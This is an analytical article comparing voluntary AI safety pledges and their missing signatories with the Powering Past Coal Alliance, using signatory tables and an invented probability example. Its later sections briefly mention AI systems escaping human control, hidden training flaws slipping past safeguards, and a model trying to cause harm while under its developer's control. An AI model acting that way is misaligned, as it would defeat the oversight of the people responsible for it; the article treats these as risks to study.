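# Voluntary AI safety pledges that leave out large developers, compared with the Powering Past Coal Alliance

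## The coal alliance and the AI safety pledges it is compared with

The Powering Past Coal Alliance is a group of governments, businesses and other organisations that have publicly pledged to give up coal power. Its members include 65 national governments, about a third of the countries in the world. But those 65 countries produce only 11% of the world's coal-fired electricity, according to *Powering Past Coal Alliance*, a review by Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) for the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation. China and India, the two largest coal users, have not joined and have no plans to phase out coal.

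Voluntary pledges on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same doubt about whether a count of signatories overstates progress when the largest parties stay outside. A government or an industry body draws up a list of promises, some companies sign it, and the organizer announces the number of signatories first. Coal is a useful case for studying this problem because countries publish how much electricity they generate from each fuel, and the alliance has existed for nine years. The figures for AI are poorer. Whether the largest AI developers are outside also varies from one pledge to the next, so it has to be checked each time.

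### The declaration and its dates

Canada and the United Kingdom launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance on 16 November 2017 at the UN climate talks in Bonn, and their ministers still chair it. A year before the launch, Canada had set a date of 2030 for giving up coal and the UK a date of 2025, according to the alliance. Twenty-five other governments joined them at the start, for a total of 27. The Sierra Club's *Coal Is Out* (2017) lists 20 countries and seven provinces, states and cities, including France, Italy, Mexico, the Pacific island of Niue and the city of Vancouver.

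The alliance is a declaration-based coalition, which parties join by endorsing a public statement. There is no binding treaty, and a member that breaks its word faces no penalty. Here, "signatory" means any government, company or other body that has endorsed a pledge of this kind, so for the coal alliance it means the same as "member".

Under the Powering Past Coal Alliance's *PPCA Declaration*, governments commit to phasing out existing unabated coal power (electricity from coal without capture and storage of the carbon dioxide) within their own territory. They also commit to a moratorium there on new coal power stations without working carbon capture. Businesses and other non-government members commit to powering their operations without coal. All members promise to support clean power through their policies and investments, restrict finance for unabated coal, and encourage their peers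 to join.

The declaration sets a deadline of 2030 for ending coal power in the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2040 for the rest of the world. The original 2017 text set the later deadline at 2050, but the alliance changed it to 2040 in 2022 to fit revised estimates of what it would take to hold global warming to 1.5°C. The countries with the earlier deadline have less coal to replace. Hoppe and Scheewel put coal's current share of electricity at 16% in OECD countries and 42% elsewhere.

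These dates appear in the preamble, as a finding about what the Paris climate agreement requires. The clause in which governments commit themselves gives no year, which may help explain how Germany could join in 2019 and then pass a law that doesn't end coal power until 2038. Hoppe and Scheewel call that date inconsistent with the alliance's own rules, but Germany sits on the steering committee and helps pay for the alliance's work.

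The declaration also has no clause on reporting or expulsion. Instead of enforcement, the Powering Past Coal Alliance has a secretariat at E3G, a climate think tank, whose staff do diplomatic outreach, arrange technical advice and finance, and put countries in touch with others that have already closed their coal plants. The alliance describes its purpose as mutual support. By that description, the lack of penalties is deliberate, since threatening hesitant governments could discourage them from joining. But outsiders can't infer much from membership alone about what a government will do.

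### Growth in members

The founders wanted 50 members by the UN climate talks at the end of 2018. They passed that number within a month if businesses and other organisations are counted. The Government of Canada's *Partners of the Powering Past Coal Alliance* (2017) lists 26 countries, eight provinces, states and cities, and 24 businesses and other organisations. In September 2019 the alliance widened its rules to admit national governments still "in the process of developing" their phase-out plans. Germany and Slovakia joined that month.

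| Date | National governments | Provinces, states and cities | Businesses and other bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 27 |
| December 2017 | 26 | 8 | 24 | 58 |
| September 2019 | 32 | 25 | 34 | 91 |
| June 2026 | 65 | 52 | 65 | 182 |

The 2019 figures are the alliance's own. The 2026 figures come from Hoppe and Scheewel, who count 65 non-government members: 18 utilities, 28 financial institutions and 19 other private organisations. The alliance's website lists 66. By either count, the number of national governments has more than tripled since the launch.

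A count of members gives every country the same weight. Fortune (2023) reported that the alliance had 50 member countries until seven more joined on one day in December 2023. The United States, one of the seven, had the third-largest fleet of coal plants in the world, while three others had none. Cyprus had never burned coal for power, Iceland had not done so since 1951, and Norway had just shut down its only plant, on Svalbard, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance's *The United States heads a group of countries making new commitments*.

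### The large coal users that did join

Despite the 11% figure, some large coal users are on the alliance's list of members, including Germany, the United States and South Korea. Many others have stayed out, including China, India, Japan, Australia, Indonesia, South Africa, Russia, Türkiye and Vietnam. Indonesia nevertheless co-chairs, with France, a commission on moving from coal to clean power that the alliance hosts.

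South Korea, which has the seventh-largest coal fleet in the world, joined in November 2025. Its government promised to build no more unabated plants and confirmed that 40 of its 61 existing plants would close by 2040. It gave no date for the other 21, but said it would decide after a public discussion, in a plan due in 2026 (Powering Past Coal Alliance, 2025). Because South Korea belongs to the OECD, its deadline under the declaration is 2030, so the alliance again accepted a large coal user on terms looser than its own timetable. Bahrain, which has never had a coal plant, joined on the same day.

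The United States is the hardest member to classify. When it joined under President Biden, it committed to building no new unabated coal plants and to phasing out existing ones, though Fortune noted that it gave no date for closing them. The administration of President Trump, in office since January 2025, has set out to do the opposite. It has used emergency orders to keep six plants from closing, and according to the US Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), published in June, it will have "saved or supported" 45 coal plants with more than 40 gigawatts of capacity. The department is also paying for projects to assess two new plants, one in Alaska and one in West Virginia. Building either without working carbon capture would break the country's commitment to build no new unabated plants. American coal power output rose by 13% in 2025, according to Rhodium Group figures in Carbon Brief's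 *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president*.

The United States does not seem to have formally left the Powering Past Coal Alliance. Neither Washington nor the alliance appears to have announced an exit. In mid-2026 the alliance's website still had a member page for the country, and Hoppe and Scheewel still counted it as a signatory. Schonhardt (2025) reported in *Trump drops 3 agreements to get countries off coal* that the administration abandoned the Just Energy Transition Partnerships in March 2025. Through these agreements, rich countries had offered to help South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal. They are separate from the alliance, but the alliance had praised American support for them when the United States joined. The United States has not disowned the alliance's pledge, but its policy conflicts with nearly all of it. When a declaration has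 no procedure for removing members, a country can stay listed long after its government has changed its mind.

### Four AI pledges

On the AI side, the parties that matter most are companies. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write, program, answer questions and plan tasks without separate training for each. Few companies can afford the computing power needed to train a frontier model, so the group is small. It has no sharp boundary, and its membership changes as models improve. A company whose best model was at the frontier in 2024 will have dropped out of the group by 2026 if it has not developed a better one.

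The pledges deal mainly with severe risks from such models. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, or it might itself act in ways its developer did not intend and cannot easily stop. Four pledges are worth comparing with the coal declaration, and their commitments are rather different.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, date from 21 May 2024, the first day of a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, and 20 had signed by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks from its models, at what threshold a risk would be intolerable, and how it will keep its models below that threshold. If it cannot, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's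 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). How much this promise restricts a company depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself with advice from outsiders such as its home government.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body in China. The commitments concern good practice inside each company. Signatories agree to set up teams and procedures for managing risk, test models for safety, protect data and computing infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the safety of frontier systems. The commitments cover similar subjects to the Seoul commitments, but seem to contain nothing like the Seoul promise to halt.

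The EU Code (the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice) appeared in July 2025 and, unlike the other three, is backed by a law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and signing the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A signatory to that chapter writes a safety framework, assesses its models against it, reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office and notifies the office of serious incidents. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Staying outside the EU Code therefore frees a developer from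 much less than staying outside the Seoul commitments does.

The newest of the four is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI in general.) The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control, each of which checks the one before:

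1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities, and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company verifies that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they bring up.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls again.
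4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Its strength is its provisions for checking, which are much more specific than those in the Seoul commitments. However, Mascellino's account of the accord includes no level of risk at which a company has to stop.

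### Why compare them, and in what order to judge

Both the coal alliance and the AI pledges rely on public declarations that no one can compel the parties to keep, though the EU Code is a partial exception. The organisers tend to cite the number of signatories as evidence of success. The alliance has reported growing from 91 members in 2019 to 165 in November 2021 and over 180 since. The UK government presented the Seoul commitments as a historic first because 16 companies from several continents had signed.

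The Powering Past Coal Alliance and the British government have both at times made claims about scale or importance, as well as counting members. When the United States joined, the alliance said that more than three quarters of coal capacity in the OECD and the EU was on track to close by 2030. The British government said that the 16 companies in its AI safety pledge were the most significant in the field. Such claims are more useful than a count of members because readers can check them against figures.

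The comparison is limited partly because the texts commit their signatories to different things. Governments that join the coal alliance promise to end an activity, while AI companies promise to continue theirs under certain checks and to stop only if the checks fail. Outsiders can verify that a power station has closed, but they need access to an AI company to know whether it has assessed a model properly.

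Judging a pledge that some large parties have not signed takes seven steps. The order matters because a poor result at a later step can undo a good one earlier. For example, a pledge may cover nearly an entire industry and still achieve nothing if the signatories ignore it.

1. List who has signed and who has not, separately for each pledge. The complaint that AI pledges leave out the biggest developers may be right about one and wrong about another.
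2. Decide whether the danger adds up across the parties. Carbon dioxide does: every tonne goes into the same atmosphere, so a country that closes its plants does some good whatever its neighbours do. A disaster with AI might instead come from a single developer, and then it matters a great deal which one is missing.
3. Calculate coverage, the share of the total that matters for which signatories account. For coal the total is electricity generated. For AI it might be computing power or users, and the choice can change the answer.
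4. Check whether signatories did what they promised. The United States shows why a list of members is no substitute for this.
5. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what signatories would have done had there been no pledge. The difficulty here is selection, the tendency of those for whom a pledge is cheap to be the ones who sign it. Norway gave up its last coal plant in the year it joined, and it would be odd to credit the alliance with the closure on that ground alone.
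6. Trace leakage, an increase in the restricted activity, outside the pledge's reach, that the restriction itself causes. If members burn less coal, its price may fall, and countries outside may burn more.
7. Judge whether a partial pledge draws in the largest parties over time. South Korea joined the coal alliance eight years after its launch; China and India, so far, have not.

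## Listing which AI developers signed and which did not

A pledge's list of signatories leaves out those who didn't sign, so it is better to start with the largest players and check which of them signed. The Powering Past Coal Alliance's member list includes Niue and Iceland, but readers have to notice for themselves that China is missing. A list of the world's largest coal users starts with China and India, which are not members, followed by the United States, which is a member but whose government is keeping old coal plants open. For AI, this means first listing the companies with the strongest models and then checking whether each has signed each pledge.

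### Fifteen developers and four pledges

A workable list for late 2026 has fifteen companies. Seven are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX), seven are Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent), and one, Mistral, is French.

Some of these choices are debatable. Microsoft and Amazon train models, but they matter more as owners of the data centres where other developers' models run. Nvidia is not on the list because it mainly sells chips, although it trains some models and has signed two of the pledges. Dropping Microsoft and Amazon as well would leave no American company on the list that has not signed the White House Accord, so the choice of companies can determine the result.

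The Chinese companies are on the list because of the quality of their models. As early as January 2025, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, judged that Chinese developers were working at the frontier, especially in models that anyone can download. DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released models that competed with OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had by then shown a much stronger successor, so the Chinese companies were close behind, which is still roughly their position.

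Each company then gets a mark for each pledge. "Signed" means that the company is on the official list. "Refused" requires a public statement from the company, since a company missing from the list may never have been invited. "Probably not asked" applies where the organisers seem to have dealt only with companies from their own country, and "absent" covers all other companies that have not signed. "Not confirmed" appears only under the Chinese commitments, and means that the company may or may not be one of the 17 signatories.

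| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code | White House Accord | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Probably not asked |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Probably not asked |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Probably not asked |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed | Probably not asked |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed | Probably not asked |
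| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Absent | Probably not asked |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Absent | Probably not asked |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | Probably not asked | Probably not asked |
| DeepSeek | Absent | Absent | Probably not asked | Signed |
| Alibaba | Absent | Absent | Probably not asked | Not confirmed |
| Moonshot | Absent | Absent | Probably not asked | Not confirmed |
| Zhipu | Signed | Absent | Probably not asked | Signed |
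| MiniMax | Signed later | Absent | Probably not asked | Not confirmed |
| ByteDance | Absent | Absent | Probably not asked | Not confirmed |
| Tencent | Absent | Absent | Probably not asked | Not confirmed |

Of the companies listed, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed all three Western pledges in full. Meta is the only one to have openly refused a pledge. Most of the other gaps have no public explanation, which limits what anyone can infer from them about a company's attitude to safety.

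### The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

The British government's announcement of the Seoul commitments in May 2024 named all seven American developers on the list, along with Mistral. Zhipu, a start-up with a large share of China's business market, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. The other seven, such as Samsung and IBM, are large or well-known, but few people would call them frontier developers. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had also joined by February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent have not signed.

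The organisers may have approached some of these five. Singer says they contacted Chinese companies before the summit, once they realised how much weaker the commitments would be without them, but he doesn't name the companies or report their answers. DeepSeek was little known outside China until January 2025, so the organisers may not have thought of it in spring 2024, but they could hardly have overlooked Alibaba and Tencent. None of the five seems to have given a public reason for staying out.

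Singer suggests why the Seoul text might have been unattractive in Beijing. Its main requirement is that companies set in advance the level of risk at which they will stop. After a damaging crackdown on technology companies, the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI for the sake of the economy, and such limits might have looked like a return to heavy regulation. Singer offers this to explain why the Chinese commitments put less weight on these limits. It could equally explain why Chinese companies held back from signing the Seoul version, though no company has confirmed this.

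Singer also expected the reluctance to fade. He pointed out that China often issues a domestic document on a subject shortly before it accepts an international one. In October 2023 it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative, and two weeks later it signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments at the first international AI safety summit. By that logic, the Chinese commitments of December 2024 could have been a step towards the Seoul commitments. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign at the Paris summit in February 2025, but the largest ones did not.

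DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but it and 16 other companies signed the Chinese safety commitments. Singer counts 16 of these 17 companies as new to promises of this kind. The exception is Zhipu, which had already signed in Seoul. Singer concluded that most companies with powerful generative models had signed one set of commitments or the other.

The Chinese commitments seem to contain no promise to halt, so the two sets are not equivalent. Chinese companies may also have had less freedom to decline to sign. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the commitments, and the ministry guides the industry alliance that organised them. According to Singer, Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the government's priorities. A company that depends on official goodwill has an obvious motive to sign. American developers were probably never expected to sign, because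 the organisers presented the commitments as a domestic initiative.

### Refusals and part-signatures under the EU Code

The European Commission's official page for the EU Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include six of the fifteen developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI was listed separately as having signed only the safety and security chapter. The page did not list Meta or any of the seven Chinese developers.

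Meta is the only company that did not sign and clearly explained why. It announced before the signing date in summer 2025 that it would not join. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta objected that the code would hold back innovation and accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed despite a similar complaint. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company, wrote that the code and the AI Act "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI". The two companies' opinions of European regulation were therefore closer than the table suggests, and a signature is weak evidence that a company approves of what it has signed.

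xAI split the difference. It accepted the safety chapter and objected to the rest, above all to the rules on copyright.

How to count a partial signature depends on what the count is for. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, but that is the only chapter that deals with severe risks, so xAI belongs with the signatories in a judgement about those risks. Many of the full signatories count for less in the same judgement. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed all three chapters, but it is unlikely to have a model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so its signature matters less for severe risks than xAI's.

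The Chinese developers could have signed the code, since any provider of a general-purpose model may do so by sending in a form, according to the European Commission. The companies appear to have given no reason for not signing. The code's main use is to show compliance with European law, so a company with no business in Europe would have little reason to sign. That is at best a partial explanation, because Europeans can download and use several of the Chinese models.

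### The shrinking list

The number of signatories to the EU Code has fallen, which is unusual for a voluntary pledge. Kroet counted about 26 companies at the start. The European Commission's page listed 28 full signatories on 17 April 2026 and 21 by 1 August. The same 21 were listed on 9 September.

Eight names were no longer on the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new. None of the nine is a well-known developer of AI models.

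The Commission does not seem to have explained the change. It warns on its page that some signatories may not appear immediately, which could explain a late addition but not eight removals. The companies may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have checked the list and removed those that do not provide a general-purpose model, since only providers are entitled to sign. Between April and August it also added a notice about a taskforce of signatories, with a link to the taskforce's rules and list of members. Drawing up that list may have given officials a reason to check who was entitled to sign, which is weak evidence for the second explanation.

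Whatever the cause, the total number of signatories fell by a quarter, while the marks showing which of the fifteen developers had signed did not change. The EU Code's total is no better than the coal alliance's as a guide to whether the parties that matter have signed, and anyone who cites the EU figure should at least give its date.

### Who signed at the White House

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Chief executives signed for five of the six companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

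The accord does not appear to have gained any signatories since. The White House again named six companies when Trump's officials met the signatories on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December list had SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so the change does not mean that one company left and another joined.

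Attendance at the White House that day does not reliably show which companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were both at the lunch where the others agreed the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported Trump's statement that a large group of AI leaders had signed the accord and named Bezos among the executives who met him, which could suggest that Amazon had signed.

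Microsoft and Amazon do not seem to have said whether they declined to sign or were never asked, and accounts of how the accord came about leave this unclear. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who were sitting next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped gather support among the guests.

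Nadella and Bezos were among those guests, so they probably had a chance to sign and, if so, chose not to, at least that day. But the published accounts don't show who received the draft. Bezos had also stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so asking him at lunch would not necessarily have been an offer to the company. The present evidence supports no more than "absent" in the table for either.

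Microsoft and Amazon probably do not dislike voluntary pledges in general, since both signed the Seoul commitments and the whole of the EU Code. In May 2026 Microsoft also agreed, along with Google and xAI, to give the US Commerce Department early versions of its models to test before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An accord intended only for companies whose own models lead the field would leave out Microsoft and Amazon, but this one seems to have been broader, since Nvidia signed it and is not known for its own models.

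Meta did the reverse, refusing the EU Code in 2025 and producing the first draft of the American accord a year later, so its objection was evidently to the European rules and not to pledges in general. A law stands behind the EU Code, while the accord, as Stan points out, came with no penalties and no timetable, a difference that would matter to a company wary of regulation. Zuckerberg described the accord as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", but two of the largest American technology companies had just attended the lunch without agreeing to it.

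There is little sign that anyone in Washington considered foreign developers. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump's guests represented the major American AI companies. On the same day, Trump told reporters that he had not wanted to cooperate much with China on AI because the United States was ahead. It would be unfair to treat Alibaba or Mistral as if they had refused to sign.

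### Other pledges with gaps

Other voluntary pledges from the same period have or appear to have similar gaps. In the EU AI Pact of September 2024, companies promised to start applying parts of the AI Act before they had to. More than a hundred signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Meta did not. It said it was concentrating on complying with the Act itself and did not rule out joining later.

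The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that leading frontier developers had endorsed them alongside Indian companies. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who made the announcement, named several of the Indian companies, including Sarvam and Soket, but referred to the others only as "leading frontier AI companies". Readers cannot tell from that phrase how many frontier developers endorsed the commitments or which ones did not.

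Chinese developers may well be among those that did not sign, since the Chinese presence at the summit was limited, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). But attendance at the summit, like attendance at the White House lunch, is only a hint of who signed. The summit also produced a separate document, the New Delhi Declaration, and its 89 signatories are not a count of the companies behind the commitments.

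A developer's absence from the New Delhi commitments would matter less than its absence from the Seoul commitments. As Vaishnaw described them, the New Delhi commitments cover research into how people use AI, meant to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and tests of how models perform in different languages and settings. Fortune called them safety commitments, but a developer could sign them without accepting any limit on a dangerous model.

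Sometimes a company is missing from a list because it made a similar promise earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of the May 2026 agreement on testing models before release, but both had made similar agreements in August 2024 with the same government body, then called the US AI Safety Institute. It is worth checking for earlier agreements like these before marking a developer as absent.

### Do the pledges leave out the biggest developers?

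The complaint that AI pledges omit the biggest developers is wrong about the Seoul commitments, if "biggest" means the leading Western companies. All eight American and French developers on the list signed them. For the EU Code, the complaint applies only to Meta, since the other seven accepted the safety chapter. Five of the eight signed the White House Accord, or five of seven if Mistral is excluded as a foreign company. The other two, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign, so the complaint is right about the accord only if they count as leading developers in their own right.

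Adding the seven Chinese companies lowers the share of developers that signed the Seoul commitments from eight out of eight to ten out of fifteen. The share falls from seven out of eight to seven out of fifteen for the safety chapter of the EU Code, and from five out of eight to five out of fifteen for the accord. None of the American developers signed the Chinese commitments, and no pledge includes both the leading American companies and most of the leading Chinese ones.

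These fractions weight every company equally, which is also the flaw in counting the coal alliance's members, so they are useful only for showing where the gaps are. The coal alliance lacks the world's two largest users of coal. The three Western AI pledges, by contrast, all include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are the most capable available. The main absentees are a group of Chinese companies close behind. China is therefore a gap in both cases, but the missing AI companies do not lead their field the way China leads in coal use.

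## Deciding whether the danger adds up across developers

Five of the fifteen developers are missing from the Seoul commitments and ten from the White House Accord. How much those gaps matter depends on how the dangers from separate developers combine. That question has to be settled before calculating the share of the industry that has signed, because the same share can correspond to very different levels of danger.

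The harm from coal emissions adds up in the same way whoever causes it, so a country's share of emissions is also its share of the harm. The alliance's members produce 11% of coal power, which is therefore a fair measure of how much they could do by closing their plants, if nobody else burned more coal as a result.

No similar rule links an AI developer's size to the danger it poses. A company with few users could cause a disaster if its model were powerful enough and its safeguards poor, while a company with a billion users might never cause one. A developer's share of users matches its share of the danger only for harms that grow with use, and the pledges deal mainly with other harms.

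### Sums, weakest efforts and best efforts

A public good is a benefit, such as clean air, that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that does not run out as more people enjoy it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. The amount equals the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule, where one person's success is enough for everybody. If three people contribute 1, 2 and 6 units, the community gets 9 units under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 6 under the best-shot rule.

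In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. If the city has one wall and its overall strength decides whether the city holds, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can get over the wall at its lowest point, the laziest builder decides the outcome. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, the best builder decides the outcome.

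Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies the same division to problems between countries. Slowing climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, eradicating polio depends on every country, and deflecting an asteroid might take only one country with a suitable missile system. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to have much effect on the climate. Their absence from a campaign against polio would do more harm, because the disease can survive in a small country and spread from there.

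The rules also affect how hard people try. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good least under the weakest-effort rule, more under the sum rule, and most under the best-effort rule. Someone who shirks under the weakest-effort rule lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, whereas under the best-effort rule each person can wait for somebody else to act. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments. But the weakest-effort rule has drawbacks for pledges. Varian shows that nobody gains by doing more than the party that cares least, and that adding parties makes the system less reliable because at least one of them is more likely to be careless.

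### Which AI harms follow which rule

Fraud, spam and other everyday misuse are the closest match to coal emissions. If models have similar safeguards, twice as much use should mean roughly twice as many scams. The essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* compares this to warming, where each tenth of a degree makes things somewhat worse and no particular temperature separates safety from disaster. The essay makes one exception, for the point at which an AI system could escape human control, which nobody can locate in advance.

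A single model could start some catastrophes, such as loss of control. Whether that happens depends on the least careful developer among those with models capable of it. For this reason, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, put unsafe development under the weakest-effort rule and compare it to infectious disease, which also starts in one place and crosses borders. Unlike a country in the polio campaign, however, a developer with weak models can be careless without undoing the others' efforts.

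Help with weapons follows the weakest-effort rule even more closely, because the attacker chooses which model to use. If four developers' models refuse to help design a pathogen but a fifth developer's equally capable model helps, the four refusals do little to stop the attacker. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes this into account when the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Google considers the extra risk from releasing a model probably low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available.

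Some defences need only one developer to invent them. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of better methods of formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as intended. Once one company or university publishes such a method, others can use it, so it hardly matters how many developers pledged to look for it. Getting developers to use it is harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and concludes that developers also need stronger incentives to adopt good practice. A defence can therefore follow the best-effort rule while researchers are inventing it and the weakest-effort rule afterwards.

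### An invented example with five developers

The most important case for these pledges is a catastrophe that one model could start. A simple example with invented figures shows what a partial pledge could do about it. Five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one company doesn't change the chance of one at another.

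Each developer has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a disaster. The chance that all five do is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. In general, if the developers' individual chances of disaster are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>5</sub>, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − p<sub>5</sub>).

Four of the five now sign a pledge and become more careful, which cuts their chances to 0.5% each. The fifth stays out and remains at 2%. The joint chance falls to 3.9%, so the pledge removes more than half of the danger even without the fifth developer.

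The result is worse if the developer that doesn't sign is a leading one whose more powerful models give it a 6% chance. The joint chance then starts at 13.3% and falls only to 7.9% when the others sign. The table compares this with the result if the leader signs.

| Who signs | Joint chance before | Joint chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five equal developers | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| All except a 6% leader | 13.3% | 7.9% |
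| The 6% leader and three of the others | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| The 6% leader alone | 13.3% | 8.2% |

The pledge has four signatories in each of the first three rows, but the remaining danger is twice as high when the leader is the one that hasn't signed. The leader signing alone reduces the danger almost as much as the other four signing together.

Small differences in yearly risk also build up. If the yearly chances stayed the same for ten years, the pledge among equal developers would lower the ten-year chance of a disaster from 64% to 33%. With the 6% leader outside the pledge, the ten-year chance would fall from 76% to 56%.

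In one respect, the example resembles coal more than the weakest-effort rule would suggest. One careless developer is enough to cause the disaster, but small independent chances nearly add up. If five developers each have a 2% chance of causing it, the combined chance is 9.6%, close to the sum of 10%. Reducing any developer's chance therefore helps, much as closing any coal plant does.

The main difference from emissions is that nobody can measure the risks being added. A developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster might be 6%, 2% or close to zero, and its number of users or chips is at best a rough guide. A developer that halves this chance will also still either cause a disaster or not, whereas a country that halves its emissions does half the damage.

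### What the example depends on

This result depends heavily on the assumed cut from 2% to 0.5%. If signing only lowered a developer's chance to 1.5%, four signatures would bring the joint chance down from 9.6% to 7.7%. There is some reason to expect a smaller cut. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to develop AI that surpasses human experts, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If every company must raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to 54%, partly because the companies respond by developing more powerful models faster.

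Whether the developers' risks are independent matters even more. Suppose instead that all five use the same training method, which sometimes produces a hidden flaw. In 2% of years the flaw is bad enough to get past ordinary safeguards, and in 0.5% of years it is bad enough to get past the signatories' better ones too. The outsider has a disaster in every year in which a signatory would have one, so the joint chance is 2% both before and after the pledge. If the outsider is a leading developer with a 6% chance of disaster, the joint chance stays at 6%. Under this assumption the weakest-effort rule holds exactly, and the four signatures do not lower the joint chance of disaster.

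Real developers probably fall between these extremes. They train their models in similar ways and could share a mistake, but they have different models, staff and safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls it naive to apply the formula for independent chances to several AI systems run by one developer, because a failed attempt by one system to cause harm would probably lead the developer to tighten its control of the rest. A failed attempt at one company could also lead other companies to tighten their controls, but only if that company told them about it.

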